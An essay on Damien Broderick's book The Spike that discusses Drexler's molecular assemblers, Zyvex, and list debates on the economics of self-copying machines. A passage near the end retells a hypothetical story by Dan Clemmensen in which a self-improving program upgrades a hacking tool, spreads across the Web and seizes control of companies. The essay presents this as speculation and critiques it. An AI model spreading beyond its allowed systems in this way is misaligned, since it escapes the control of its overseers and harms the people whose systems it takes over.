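# Damien Broderick on nanotechnology and molecular assemblers in The Spike

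## What did The Spike take from Eric Drexler?

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist, critic and science writer who wrote or edited about 74 books. *The Spike*, a popular account of runaway technological change, is among his best-known non-fiction books. Reed published it in Melbourne in 1997, and Forge published an updated edition in New York in 2001.

"The Spike" was Broderick's name for what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had called the technological singularity, a point past which change comes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. The name refers to the shape of a graph. As advances in computing, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and nanotechnology feed on one another, the curve of change steepens until it looks vertical. Broderick expected the Spike in the first half of the twenty-first century.

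Nanotechnology takes up more of *The Spike* than artificial intelligence or uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). The book focuses on the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for assemblers, programmable machines that would build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design calls for them. The first edition's index, which Broderick (1997) posted to an online mailing list as *SPIKE: The Index!*, runs to page 272. The entry for "minting", Broderick's word for manufacture by assemblers, covers about 130 pages, compared with about 60 for uploading and about 40 for artificial intelligence. Drexler's entry covers about 70 pages, roughly twice as many as the entry for Vinge, whose idea gave the book its subject.

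### From the ribosome to the assembler

Drexler's argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986) starts from ribosomes, the molecular machines of protein and RNA that build proteins in living cells. A ribosome moves along a strand of RNA, which carries instructions copied from DNA, and links amino acids in the order those instructions specify. Drexler likened this to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched paper tape. He argued that ribosomes prove that machines of molecular size can follow a program and build complex molecules.

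Chemists stir molecules together in a liquid and can't control where they bump and react. Drexler asked his readers to picture a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, and a chemist who wants to replace just one of them, five up and three across from a certain bump. Stirring will almost never do this, but a machine could, by gripping the large molecule and bringing a small reactive one up against the chosen spot. Making bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position is called mechanosynthesis.

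Drexler later gave a worked example for carbon in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley. A tool carries a small molecule that ends in a highly reactive carbon atom. The tool moves this atom into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The atom now has bonds to the workpiece on one side and a double bond to the tool on the other. A quarter turn of the tool breaks half of that double bond, and a straight pull breaks the other half, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

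Molecular tapes would control the machines in *Engines of Creation*, as they do ribosomes. A ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, but these machines would handle many kinds of small molecule and attach each one anywhere on the workpiece.

Drexler proposed to build the first assembler in stages, starting with proteins, since genetic engineers could already make cells produce any protein they specified. He admitted that designing one that would fold into a useful shape was much harder. Proteins also stop working when dry, freeze when chilled and cook when heated, so engineers would use protein machines to build sturdier ones. An early machine might only add carbon atoms to a small spot, layer on layer, to grow a diamond fibre over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Later ones would make small solid parts of metal, ceramic or diamond. These parts would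 form a second generation of machines that could work in acid or vacuum and use almost any reactive molecule as a tool. Drexler called these second-generation machines assemblers, and wrote that they would build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

That last ability matters most for cost. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains it with a potato, which contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet costs less than a dollar a pound, because a potato with some soil, water, air and sunlight makes more potatoes. An assembler that copied itself would be cheap for the same reason. (It is also where the fear of "gray goo" comes from, machines that copy themselves without limit.)

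Drexler responded to the obvious physical objections, usually by pointing to the cell. Heat makes molecules jitter, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads its work. He argued that evolution never produced assemblers because it moves by small changes, and life cannot shut down its protein-making machinery to install a replacement. He concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that the new technology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036.

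The argument relies heavily on the ribosome, perhaps too heavily. The ribosome proves that a programmable molecular machine can string amino acids together in water, but not that a protein machine can lay down diamond, or that soft machines can build the hard ones Drexler wanted. The physicist Richard Jones doubted this last step when he spoke to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field. Drexler had arguments from chemistry for both steps, some of them good, but no working example of either.

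Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave figures for the mature system. According to Open Philanthropy's list of them, machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and each device would perform more than a million operations a second. They would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours, and a production system could double its own equipment in the same time. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, finishing in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could make that many by ordinary means, but a single device could multiply to that number in a little over fifty doublings.

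Drexler also narrowed the claim over the years. He told Open Philanthropy that his mature proposal does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

### Why "minting"?

Broderick (2000), in *Re: the economics of transition to nanotech*, a message to the same online circle, wrote that the first edition already contained an ample account of Drexler's approach from *Engines* to *Nanosystems*. He added vocabulary rather than a rival mechanism, using "minting" for molecular manufacturing and "mint" for a mature assembler system.

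The word "minting" evidently comes from an abbreviation, since the index explains it as "Molecular Nanotechnology, or MNT", and adding a vowel to MNT gives "mint". It also suggests a place that stamps out identical valuable objects, which probably appealed to Broderick as a novelist. In *what they're saying about THE SPIKE*, Broderick (2001) cheerfully passed on an Amazon review by a reader in Berkeley who complained of his "annoying habit" of inventing names for things that already had them, with "minting" and "spike" as the examples.

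The reader had a point, but a new word like "minting" would avoid confusion. By the late 1990s "nanotechnology" covered a great deal of chemistry and materials science unrelated to programmable assembly, so someone who read that a laboratory had made progress in nanotechnology could easily take it for progress towards assemblers.

### "Cargo cult" science

The confusion had already helped to start a public quarrel. In April 1996 *Scientific American* ran a six-page news story, *Waiting for Breakthroughs*, by its staff writer Gary Stix about a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired. Stix (1996) contrasted the "nanoists", who foresaw global abundance from manipulating single atoms, with researchers who actually worked at that scale and did not believe them.

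Stix's case can be pieced together from the angry letters in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*. He argued that many experimenters who worked on moving atoms discounted Drexler's theoretical programme. David Jones had asked in *Nature* how a swarm of assemblers would deal with energy and heat, and how instructions would reach each of them. Stix also compared Drexler to Mr. Peabody, the professorial cartoon dog, and closed with a long quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman on "cargo cult science", work that has the outward forms of science but lacks the substance.

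Carl Feynman, a computer scientist and the physicist's son, replied that he had talked with his father at length about nanotechnology and that the quotation misused his father. He wrote that analysing a device before anyone can build it is not cargo cult science, since by that standard astronautics was cargo cult science before Sputnik. David Forrest, a materials engineer, complained that Stix had run different technologies together. He ranked six of them by how much control they give over the paths of atoms and molecules, starting with the least. Etching circuits on silicon ranked first, ribosomes fourth, and the scanning probe microscope, which can push single atoms around but can't build much with them, fifth. Assemblers ranked sixth and were the only technology on the list that did not yet exist. The magazine printed Carl Feynman's letter that August. Its editors answered that readers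 of the institute's critique would find few specific errors in it.

The letter-writers were right to reject the charge of pseudoscience. Drexler published calculations that other people could check, and working out a machine's design in advance is ordinary engineering. But the letters hardly address the experimenters' doubt, which was about how to make such machines. A year later, *Scientific American*'s website praised NASA simulations of gears made from carbon nanotubes, and the Foresight Institute counted this as a vindication in its own (very partisan) chronology of the dispute. A simulation like that can show that a gear would hold together and turn, but not how to make one. Forrest himself expected complex assemblers to need more than a decade of work.

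Broderick discussed the quarrel openly. The 1997 index lists Stix on nine pages and also has entries for "Cargo cult", Mr. Peabody and Carl Feynman.

### Burkhead and the genies

Lyle Burkhead, a second sceptic, gets more room in the index than Stix. He was a member of the transhumanist mailing lists. Porter (1997), in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, was glad to find that the book also records the culture of those lists. Burkhead appears as "Augustine", opposite John K. Clark as "Pelagius". The names come from a fifth-century dispute in which Augustine rejected Pelagius's view that people could become good by their own efforts.

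Burkhead ran a website called Geniebusters and was still defending it two years after the book came out. In *Re: Geniebusters*, Burkhead (1999) defined his target as the "genie" hypothesis, the idea that artificial minds at least as intelligent as people will work for us for free. He did not object to small machines. His example was a man who decides to run a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi Arabian oil field and pump the oil out. The plan is merely eccentric if he has a free staff of tireless engineers. Otherwise, even with a splendid digging machine, he still needs everyone else that a pipeline company employs.

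Burkhead raised the same objection to the household factory. Billy Brown, another list member, had argued that a general-purpose fabricator working in a sealed chamber would be about as complex as an automated factory. It would need human supervision but would replace the whole "ecology" of factories that make different goods. Burkhead replied that another factory has to make the sealed chamber, that this factory's machines and computers also have to come from somewhere, and that a contractor has to put up the building.

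This is a good objection to the first fabricator but a weaker one to the thousandth. Drexler's scheme depends on machines that make their own successors, and a fabricator that can produce its own chamber, computers and walls no longer needs outside suppliers for them. If it can produce only nine-tenths of them, it still needs suppliers, and the missing tenth sets the price. Nobody on either side could say which it would be. Smith (1999) thought Burkhead's was the first good critique of *Engines* he had seen. In *Re: No Singularity?*, he compared the situation to nuclear power, where the promise of energy "too cheap to meter" rested on a true fact about how much energy a nuclear reaction releases, but the electricity did not turn out to be free.

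Others on the list were less impressed. Brown (1999), in *Geniebusters*, accused Burkhead of making sweeping statements about fields he obviously knew nothing about. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Geniebusters*, called the site a straw man because it attacked a popular simplification that serious discussion had moved far beyond. Burkhead answered that he was attacking Drexler's own statements, and that Drexler had never withdrawn them. He quoted Drexler's introduction to the online edition of *Engines*: "There's not much I'd change in Engines if rewritten today".

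I think Burkhead made the stronger case in this exchange, because by his account even his most hostile critics did not expect the sudden breakthrough that *Engines* describes. Drexler later conceded some of the argument. In a comment on a journal article about gray goo, he wrote that the gray goo stories grew from statements in *Engines* about ideas that were "thoroughly obsolete" by the time of *Nanosystems*.

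### A company with a plan

Reviewers of the first edition of The Spike wanted more real examples of progress and a proper economic account of how anyone would develop assemblers and pay for them. They were also scathing about Drexler, for reasons that Broderick wrote "escape me". In January 2000, he posted a draft passage for the revised edition that offered a company as a real example of progress.

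Zyvex opened in Richardson, Texas, in April 1997. Its founder, Jim Von Ehr, had written to *Scientific American* to defend Drexler. The company's stated goal was to build an assembler and sell it to manufacturers, who would use it to make products for markets they already knew. It expected its first revenue in five to ten years.

The machine that Zyvex described might at first be the size of a large wardrobe or more, about one metre by two by two. It would draw its power and instructions from outside, and Broderick thought of it as a descendant of the atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a very fine tip. Ideally it could copy itself, and even make an improved version, under the direction of engineers. The first generation would misplace one in 10⁶ atoms, and a mature system one in 10¹² or fewer. The cellular machinery that Drexler had cited has an error rate below one in 10¹¹,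 so a mature system would have to be about ten times as accurate as that benchmark. Zyvex thought the first generation could make meaningful structures even with an error rate 100,000 times higher than the benchmark.

Each assembler would have a million manipulators, each placing 1,000 molecular building blocks a second, for a total of 10⁹ placements a second. Broderick warned that this was "not a great deal in visible terms", and simple arithmetic confirms this. If each block is a single carbon atom, with a mass of about 2 × 10⁻²³ grams, the three generations in the draft compare as follows.

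| Generation | Placements per second | Output | Time to make one gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10⁹ | about 0.6 micrograms a year | about 1.6 million years |
| Second | 10¹⁵ | about 0.6 grams a year | about 1.6 years |
| Third | 10²⁴ | about 20 grams a second | about a twentieth of a second |

Larger blocks would help, but even with 1,000 atoms in each, the first machine would make only 0.6 milligrams a year, too little to sell by weight. The third generation is an industrial plant that produces more than a tonne and a half a day. At 1,000 placements a second, it would need 10²¹ manipulators, and even at the *Nanosystems* rate of a million a second, it would need 10¹⁸. Only machines that can build other machines could supply that many. Broderick says in the draft that the assembler would "ideally" copy itself, but the plan can't get past the first row of the table unless it does.

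Zyvex planned to approach this gradually, beginning with microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), machines with parts measured in thousandths of a millimetre. Parts of that size are thousands of atoms across, but engineers knew how to make them and could watch them work under a microscope. The next step might be an assembler that picked up ready-made carbon nanotubes and bonded them into rods and pipes stronger and lighter than steel. This assembler would not need the hard vacuum or difficult temperatures of more ambitious designs, and would not make diamond. By 1999 the company had announced a first product, the Zybot Mark 1, a micromanipulator with two small grippers to help make more elaborate MEMS devices.

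Zyvex's approach differed from the one in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler started with proteins, which are already molecular, and worked towards harder materials; he still preferred soft, biological starting points when he spoke to Open Philanthropy many years later. Zyvex started with hard machines and hoped to work down to molecules. Its engineers would have rigid parts and programmable control from the first day, but none of the chemistry. A gripper that can hold a microscopic gear cannot make a chosen bond between two atoms, and shrinking it would not change that. On its website, the company said that all it needed was a suitable reaction, a suitable catalyst, a suitable positioning device and some luck in getting the catalyst onto the tip. It then asked, "Does that sound hard?" and answered, "Yes." Broderick liked the honesty. He wrote that each Zybot would make finer gadgets than the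 last, "all the way down, perhaps".

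## What did Broderick think cheap assemblers would do to the economy?

Zyvex hoped to sell assemblers, but a customer with a machine that copies itself never needs to buy another. Broderick (2000), in *the economics of transition to nanotech*, put this problem to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, and asked for help with the economics in his revised edition. He still thought cheap assemblers might lead to an economy based on gifts, but the transition bothered him, and he asked "who pays, and why?"

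### Who pays for a machine that copies itself?

Broderick compared investing in nanotechnology to investing in a machine that counterfeits money or turns lead into gold. If the machine works, everyone soon has one and nobody needs to pay for what it makes. An investor who believed nanotechnology's most enthusiastic supporters might do better to invest in hamburger franchises.

Broderick answered that nobody has to pay for the final machine in advance. In his account, Drexler's route had four stages, each of which would have to make a profit while the next was developed in the laboratory. Computers had followed a similar path. At first only governments and their militaries could afford them, then huge businesses, then smaller businesses that wanted spreadsheets, and finally secretaries and students who wanted word processors. The people who bought computers in the 1950s weren't trying to fund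 the home computer. In a later message, Broderick described the plan as building "a clunky thing", then a better small thing, then a smaller one still, and selling each for what it adds to existing industry. Zyvex had much the same plan.

Broderick cited George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who doubted much of what Drexler said, as evidence that industry would want new, cheaper methods. In an interview with Rotman (1998), in *Nanotech*, Whitesides put the cost of a new chip plant at $3 billion to $10 billion. Investors want a return of perhaps 20 percent a year, and a plant stays state of the art for only a few years. If the owners of a $10 billion plant have three years to recover their money, the plant must bring in about $5.3 billion a year above its running costs. That covers the $2 billion annual return and a third of the original $10 billion.

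Whitesides, though, expected inexpensive electronics with parts about a micrometre across, not cheap assemblers. They would go into products like an electronic newspaper that people read once and throw away. Broderick thought such products would provide some of the industrial base for smaller machines. That is possible, but Whitesides saw no way to build tiny machines that swim through the bloodstream, and he complained that Drexler took large devices and simply imagined them smaller. His remarks support the first stage of Broderick's path but provide little evidence about the last.

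Bradbury (2000), in *the economics of transition to nanotech*, thought the chip-plant figures were misleading. After making the best processors for two to four years, a plant can make simpler chips for another two to four, and then MEMS. Over eight years, the same $10 billion plant needs to bring in only about $3.3 billion a year.

Bradbury suggested splitting minting into three technologies with different investors. This is a better answer to the funding puzzle than Broderick's, because no single investor has to believe in the whole scheme. Biotechnology companies would pay for programmable self-replication, which could make parts as cheap as wood or crops. Robotics and construction companies would pay for parts that assemble themselves. Only the third technology, building in diamond-like materials molecule by molecule, needed Drexler's hardest chemistry, and its first customers would be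 rocket builders and others who need extreme performance. Much of the economic change could then come without a true assembler.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, didn't see much of a puzzle. His answer to whether industry would develop a cheap way to turn lead into gold was "You betcha!" He said De Beers, which dominated the diamond trade, might have a chance of suppressing a machine that turned oil into diamonds, perhaps by buying up the patents. But no company dominates manufacturing as a whole, so suppressing an assembler would take at least as much coordination between governments as the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

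Hanson was right that existing manufacturers couldn't block the machine, but he didn't explain how its inventor would make money. A company that sells a self-copying machine creates a competitor with every sale. It could instead keep the machine and sell the goods, or sell a version that can't copy itself. Either could be very profitable, but would also delay the day when everyone owns such a machine.

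Hanson also objected to a claim Broderick had borrowed from the Australian politician Barry Jones. In *Sleepers, Wake!*, Jones wrote that miniaturisation allows output to rise exponentially while total inputs of energy, labour, capital, space and time fall exponentially, and that nothing remotely like this had happened before. Hanson called this "completely wrong" because standard economic growth follows the same pattern. The inputs needed for each unit of output have indeed been falling for a long time, but total inputs have not, since the world uses far more energy than it did two centuries ago. Still, Jones's claim is hard to believe if he meant total inputs, and commonplace if he meant inputs per unit. Bradbury sided with Hanson and added that the pattern lasts only until the market is saturated.

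### Free designs and a guaranteed income

Broderick expected that once somebody had a working matter compiler, most of the remaining work would be design, and he thought people would do much of it for free. His model was open-source software such as the Linux operating system, which volunteers improve and share. Enthusiasts would stay up all night writing programs for the compiler. Some would sell their programs until pirates copied them, and others would give them away for the esteem of their peers, as graffiti writers work for fame. If the machines were cheap too, the result might be a gift economy, in which people gain standing instead of payment for what they give away.

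Broderick's draft had "a hundred million nano hackers" doing this. Another list member guessed that only 1,000 to 10,000 people in the world were capable of it. Broderick replied that a billion people might be online by then and considered changing the number to a hundred thousand or a million, but then conceded that it should realistically be a thousand. A thousand designers could still supply everybody with a good chair, since a finished file costs almost nothing to copy, but they would need a long time to design everything a department store sells.

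Ramez Naam, who had read the 1997 edition, thought design work would keep capitalism going. He pointed out that large software packages take millions of hours of work, which companies pay for because they expect to earn the money back. Designs for mints would be at least as demanding, so he expected the law to protect them as intellectual property. Even with Linux, companies like Red Hat charged for support and documentation.

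Yudkowsky gave the best defence of free designs, which was that they could win on quality without relying on generosity. He cited the programmer Eric S. Raymond's argument that open-source code develops faster and works better than private code. If the same were true of nanotechnology designs, nobody would buy a clunky private "spacewagon" (Yudkowsky's word for a ship carrying enough nanotechnology to start an asteroid colony) when a more reliable one was free.

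This explains why a design might be free, but not why the material or the machine would be. Broderick made a similar distinction. He expected the gift economy to supply much of the software, but only after industry had spent heavily on the first desktop compiler. He also noted that open source works only if its makers earn their income from services. Hanson doubted that a gift economy would be stable. In a later message, he argued that open source accounted for a minuscule share of software effort, that people gained enormously by specialising, and that nobody gave away raw materials that were cheap enough to transport and process to be useful.

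Broderick's second proposal for people whose work lost its value was a guaranteed income, which he recommends in *The Spike*. In September 1997, a list member suggested that society might become rich enough to use machines to give everyone a minimum standard of living without stigma. Broderick replied that this was pretty much the view he took in the book, but admitted he hadn't really dealt with how to redistribute existing wealth. He knew most of the list detested the idea of government taking a share of what people produced, but he asked whether anything other than a tax office could create and maintain such an income. He thought that, once in place, it might let governments get rid of a good deal of bureaucracy.

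The guaranteed income and the gift economy seem to belong to different periods. A guaranteed income is useful while things still have prices, and a full gift economy would hardly need one. Broderick implied as much when he wrote that, if minting worked, matters would eventually sort themselves out or "blow all to grey hell". The income would support people in the meantime. It would also address his worry about open source, because designers could then afford to work for nothing.

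### Who would own the mints?

All of this depends on who controls the machines. *Cultural Dominants and Differential MNT Uptake* (Broderick, 2006) describes three possibilities, based partly on a scheme by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the effects of molecular manufacturing. A society concerned mainly with security would put the machines under strong central control and decide who received their goods. A commercial society would use the power of the state and large corporations to restrict the machines or turn them to its own uses. A society that valued shared information would try to spread them as widely as possible and resist corporate ownership and copyright.

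In 2000 Broderick had leaned towards the third outcome. John Clark argued that people would fund free mints for the same reason they already give hundreds of billions of dollars to charity, and Broderick thought this explained why there would be free food and clothing compilers on street corners. He expected these to be a brief stage before everyone owned an "anything box", a household mint that makes almost any object, unless governments banned the boxes as too dangerous. He thought the rich would not keep mints to themselves, mainly because mints could be copied cheaply. If a mint can make another mint, one generous owner or one thief is enough to start spreading them.

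Two details that Naam noticed in the first edition count against this. By his account, the book gives a safety rule that nobody should make a tiny machine able to copy itself outside controlled conditions, and it describes vats, pumps and larger machines that fit the finished pieces together. Naam concluded that people would still need factories. If protecting people from runaway machines means that only licensed sites may run self-copying ones, the owners of those sites would have a monopoly. They would decide how many mints exist, and households would have to buy or rent one from them.

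Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, which Broderick had in mind when he wrote about street-corner compilers, describes a world like that. Most people in it can use very capable matter compilers, but they can't get machines that reproduce themselves. The compilers depend on the Feed, a centrally controlled supply of raw material, and the authorities fear a rival technology called the Seed, which wouldn't need the Feed. Phoenix observed that the novel's limit on self-reproducing machines comes from policy, not technology.

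Damon Knight's *A for Anything*, which came out in 1959 as *The People Maker*, is much darker. In it, a device called the Gismo duplicates anything, including other Gismos and human beings. Western society collapses almost at once. Martial law fails, and brutal men seize slaves and replace them with copies when they wear out. Within fifty years America is a feudal society in which nothing new happens. Broderick knew that the Gismo breaks the laws of physics, since it needs no raw material, but he thought real matter compilers would make the novel's worst consequences possible.

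Knight's economics make more sense than his physics. When goods cost nothing, personal service is one of the few things still worth having, and people with enough power may take it by force. But the slavery in the novel also depends on copying people, which a household mint would not do. Broderick wondered whether authoritarian states might hold together better than rich consumer societies, and whether poorer communities might share the machines in ways unfamiliar to the West.

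### How much would goods cost?

Bradbury thought the comparison with counterfeiting had misled Broderick. A counterfeiter swaps worthless paper for something valuable, but people who buy goods from a mint pay what those goods are worth, and supply and demand still set the price. Drexler had never said that things would be free, only that complicated things would cost about as much as bulk materials. Even the sand and salt that Moscow spreads on its streets cost something. Energy would also cost money, so a company that made diamond parts with less energy than its rivals could undercut them. Design and testing would still cost money, and people who already had one of everything would buy only what was much better or very different.

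In January 2000 Hanson put manufacturing industries at less than 18 percent of GDP, and some of that went to sales, transport and storage. Even if manufacturing and design both became free, people would still be paying for more than 70 percent of what they bought.

Broderick (2000), in *Robin on nanotech-gift economy*, replied by imagining a society that pays half its people to pray and perform fertility magic, and then loses its faith. Half the jobs disappear, but nobody has fewer useful things. He suspected that many service jobs were like this, because if anything boxes were everywhere, sales staff would have nothing to sell and trucks would have little to carry. He accepted that raw materials would be a bottleneck, because people can't make everything out of cheap diamond.

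Hanson told Broderick that he didn't have a clear picture of the economy he lived in. Most people in skyscrapers are not there to move goods from factories to homes, and Hanson later listed some of what they and other service workers provide, including insurance, education, hotels, medicine and legal advice. Broderick cheerfully agreed that he didn't get out much, but he expected AI to do much of this work too. He pictured a world in 2025 or 2030 with fairly smart AI agents and with mints in homes and community centres, where a family would throw a broken car into a "goop pool" and pull out a new one in the morning. He admitted that he was probably being glib and "confusing decades".

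Hanson had already objected that assuming advanced AI is very different from assuming early nanotechnology. He added that thirty more years of faster computers would not necessarily produce the human-level software needed to replace office workers. Whether or not he was right about AI, he had found the weak point in Broderick's argument, because most of the disruption Broderick described comes from machines that do office work, while an assembler makes goods.

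Alejandro Dubrovsky suggested that people might not need the other 70 percent. If free designs were good enough to live on, many would drop out of trade altogether. Hanson replied that people could already do something similar, but almost nobody did. Someone with $30,000 could move to a poor country and pay local people $2,000 a year for comfortable food, clothing and housing, without ever working again. (This requires a return of nearly 7 percent a year.)

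### Hanson's five percent

Three years later, Hanson (2003) gave more exact figures in *Social Implications of Nanotech*. He estimated that manufacturing accounts for about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, and that about a third of that goes to physical capital, meaning machines and buildings. On a $100 product, manufacturing would cost $15, including $5 for physical capital. If assemblers eliminated that $5 and changed nothing else, the product would cost $95.

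Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, asked why Hanson didn't count labour as a saving too. An assembler system would have to be fully automatic, since nobody can repair an assembly line five micrometres long. Full automation could remove most of the $15. A machine at the local shop would also save on transport and warehousing, which add to the cost of modern products many times over because each part and material has its own supply chain. Simple organic chemicals should cost less than the many materials that industry now extracts in complicated ways.

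Hanson explained that he had meant physical capital alone. He had already argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that control over atoms directly promises only to make physical capital cheap. The other savings need a factory that manages its own quality control, waste and errors, which he thought would take AI far more advanced than any that existed. Phoenix didn't see how anyone could consider one saving without the others when they all come from the same machine, but gave no figure for the others. The five percent is best read as a minimum, the saving from cheap machines if people still have to run them and ship what they make.

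They also disagreed about whether the machines would sit idle. Hanson pointed out that a factory working at full capacity has no spare time, so the extra cost of one more product falls close to the cost of its raw material only if machines usually stand unused, as home computers do. Phoenix thought the machines would usually be idle. He calculated that a machine smaller than a micrometre would have to double about 60 times to become a factory of one cubic metre. To do that within a year, it would have to double every six days, and an owner who can double a factory in less than a week will rarely run short of capacity. This argument is sound if assemblers can copy themselves, but Hanson was trying to allow for people who thought they couldn't, or wouldn't for a long time.

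Hanson turned the discussion into a short paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, and thanked Broderick and Phoenix for their comments. He added one assumption at a time to show which costs each one removes.

| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens to costs |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Factories can put some atoms where they want | New products appear, at costs that depend on the method |
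| General plants | One plant makes many kinds of goods | Design and retooling get cheaper |
| Local production | Small, almost fully automatic plants in or near homes | Transport and production labour mostly disappear |
| Over-capacity | Local plants so cheap that they are usually idle | The cost of using a plant becomes very low, and design, marketing and regulation dominate |
| Self-reproduction | A plant copies itself in much less than a year | The first owner may gain a large and sudden cost advantage |

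Broderick's gift economy needs at least the fourth scenario, and people would also have to give away their designs. Hanson agreed that local plants would let hobbyists design products, as home computers had let them write programs. But he could also imagine factories being nearly free while consumers spent most of their income on a few "lifestyle packages", each giving them the right to use the files for a wide range of clothes, furniture and food.

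### Plenty without purpose

Naam's last objection in 2000 was that if people could meet all their needs without effort, some would still work out of curiosity or pride, but perhaps more would be happy to do nothing useful. Broderick raised a worse possibility in *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and "Feelies"* (2006), a short piece for *The Futurist* that returned to a danger he had discussed in *The Spike* nearly a decade earlier. Very cheap molecular manufacturing might end poverty but leave people with no discipline or meaning except local status and violence. He thought that well-fed young men with nothing to do often find a purpose in fighting one another, and that a world of plenty could break down into gang wars.

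Broderick considered keeping people quiet with pleasure, as the rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* do with the drug soma and "feelies", films the audience can feel. He wrote that this might help, but he also called it "a sickening prospect".

Broderick offered no evidence that plenty causes gangs. His fear also depends on minting ending most people's jobs as well as their poverty. If Hanson was right that people would keep paying for most of what they now buy, most of them would still have jobs. Broderick didn't expect the problem to last, because he thought the stranger changes of the Spike would probably overwhelm it.

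## How did Broderick connect assemblers to superintelligence, and what did he fear?

In his economics, Broderick mostly assumes that people will still run the world when cheap mints arrive. In the last chapter of *The Spike*, which he also published in abridged form as "Tearing Toward the Spike", he considers what happens if something smarter takes over. He describes several paths to the Spike, including self-improving AI, augmented human brains, uploading, an Internet that makes groups of people smarter, biotechnology and assemblers. If one path fails, the others stay open, and progress on one can speed up another.

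Assemblers are a path of their own, running from MEMS to the household anything box. Other paths also use them, to build fast computers and scan brains. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, wrote that fully developing machine intelligence "might very well require nanotech", or at least a thorough command of biology. Despite his enthusiasm, he was uncertain about the timing. On his ten-point scale of "bogosity", where the flat Earth scores 10 and evolution scores zero, he gave near-future nanotechnology a 5, the same score as parapsychology, human-level AI and superintelligence.

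### Faster computers and scanned brains

Assemblers could most obviously help AI by making computing cheap. Broderick describes a 1995 talk in which Vinge discussed how much computing power might be needed. Some optimists thought machines a hundred or a thousand times better than existing ones could match the human mind, which would put human-level AI between 2005 and 2030. Others thought the brain does much of its processing inside individual cells, so machines would have to be a million times better. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold gain takes about ten years, a thousandfold fifteen, and a millionfold thirty.

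Those doublings can't all come from shrinking ordinary transistors, because a transistor has to contain at least a few atoms. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology at Xerox and later at Zyvex, argued that the chip industry's needs would force it to develop atomically precise manufacturing. The industry had the money and a good reason to spend it, but it would still have to work out the chemistry. Even then, a machine that makes perfect chips may be unable to make anything else, including a copy of itself.

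Porter thought assemblers would bring the Singularity sooner than the usual forecasts. In October 1997, projections from Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, put it in 2025 or 2035. Porter estimated that computers made of sliding molecular rods would match the computing power projected for the late 2010s, and Porter could imagine the first assembler by 2005 or even 2000. By these estimates, assemblers would bring the Spike forward by a decade or more but wouldn't be essential to it.

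Molecular electronics, which replaces transistors with individual atoms and molecules, was another way to get the computing power. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote that until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics changed his mind, and he now expected machines a million times as powerful as personal computers by 2030. Molecular electronics would need very small parts, but not a general-purpose machine that builds them one molecule at a time.

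Uploading might depend more heavily on assemblers. Copying a mind would require recording how billions of neurons connect, and probably the condition of each connection. Machines small enough to work inside the brain might be able to do this. But another way is to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them under a microscope.

### AI that builds its own hardware

A self-improving AI could also help develop assemblers, since it could design and build its own hardware. Drexler had described both effects in *Engines of Creation*. Assemblers would make computers smaller than a synapse and a million times faster, and automated engineering systems would speed up the development of assemblers.

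The loop works only if building keeps up with design. An AI that designs a better chip in an afternoon may still have to wait years for a factory that can make it. With mature assemblers, the chip might be ready the same day, and the AI could start on the next one. Broderick quotes Vinge's question about the first machine to match a human mind: "What do you build five months after that?" Assemblers matter most at this point because they remove the slowest step, which is manufacturing.

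Broderick also reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that software alone might be enough to produce superintelligence, without assemblers. A program that can improve its own code may get better at improving code, and it can install each new version without waiting for a factory. Slow hardware would delay this process but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert, made up a story to show what this might look like. At two in the morning, a student at MIT connects a decision-support program to a database and has the program improve itself. The program then improves the operating system and a hacking program, and spreads to the workstations in the dormitory. By six it is running across the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day the student controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, without anyone having built a new machine.

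Broderick called Clemmensen's date for the Singularity, before May 2006, "preposterous". He also reported that Hanson thought the idea was wishful thinking, since computers had been joining the Internet for years without any sign of a takeoff. That is fair evidence against an Internet that becomes intelligent simply because it is large, but it is weaker evidence against a program that can redesign itself, because nobody had connected one. The weaker part of Clemmensen's story is the assumption that every improvement makes the next one easier. A program might quickly fix the obvious inefficiencies in its code and then find nothing else that helps.

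So assemblers aren't strictly necessary for a Spike if software can improve itself far enough, and they speed things up a great deal if it can't. It is more doubtful that they would be enough on their own. Broderick, Hanson and Phoenix could argue in some detail about an economy of mints, but the Spike is supposed to be the point where such predictions fail. An anything box in every home would be an enormous change, but people could still understand the world around it. It would probably lead to a Spike only if somebody used it to make better minds.

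### "Wrong, but interesting"

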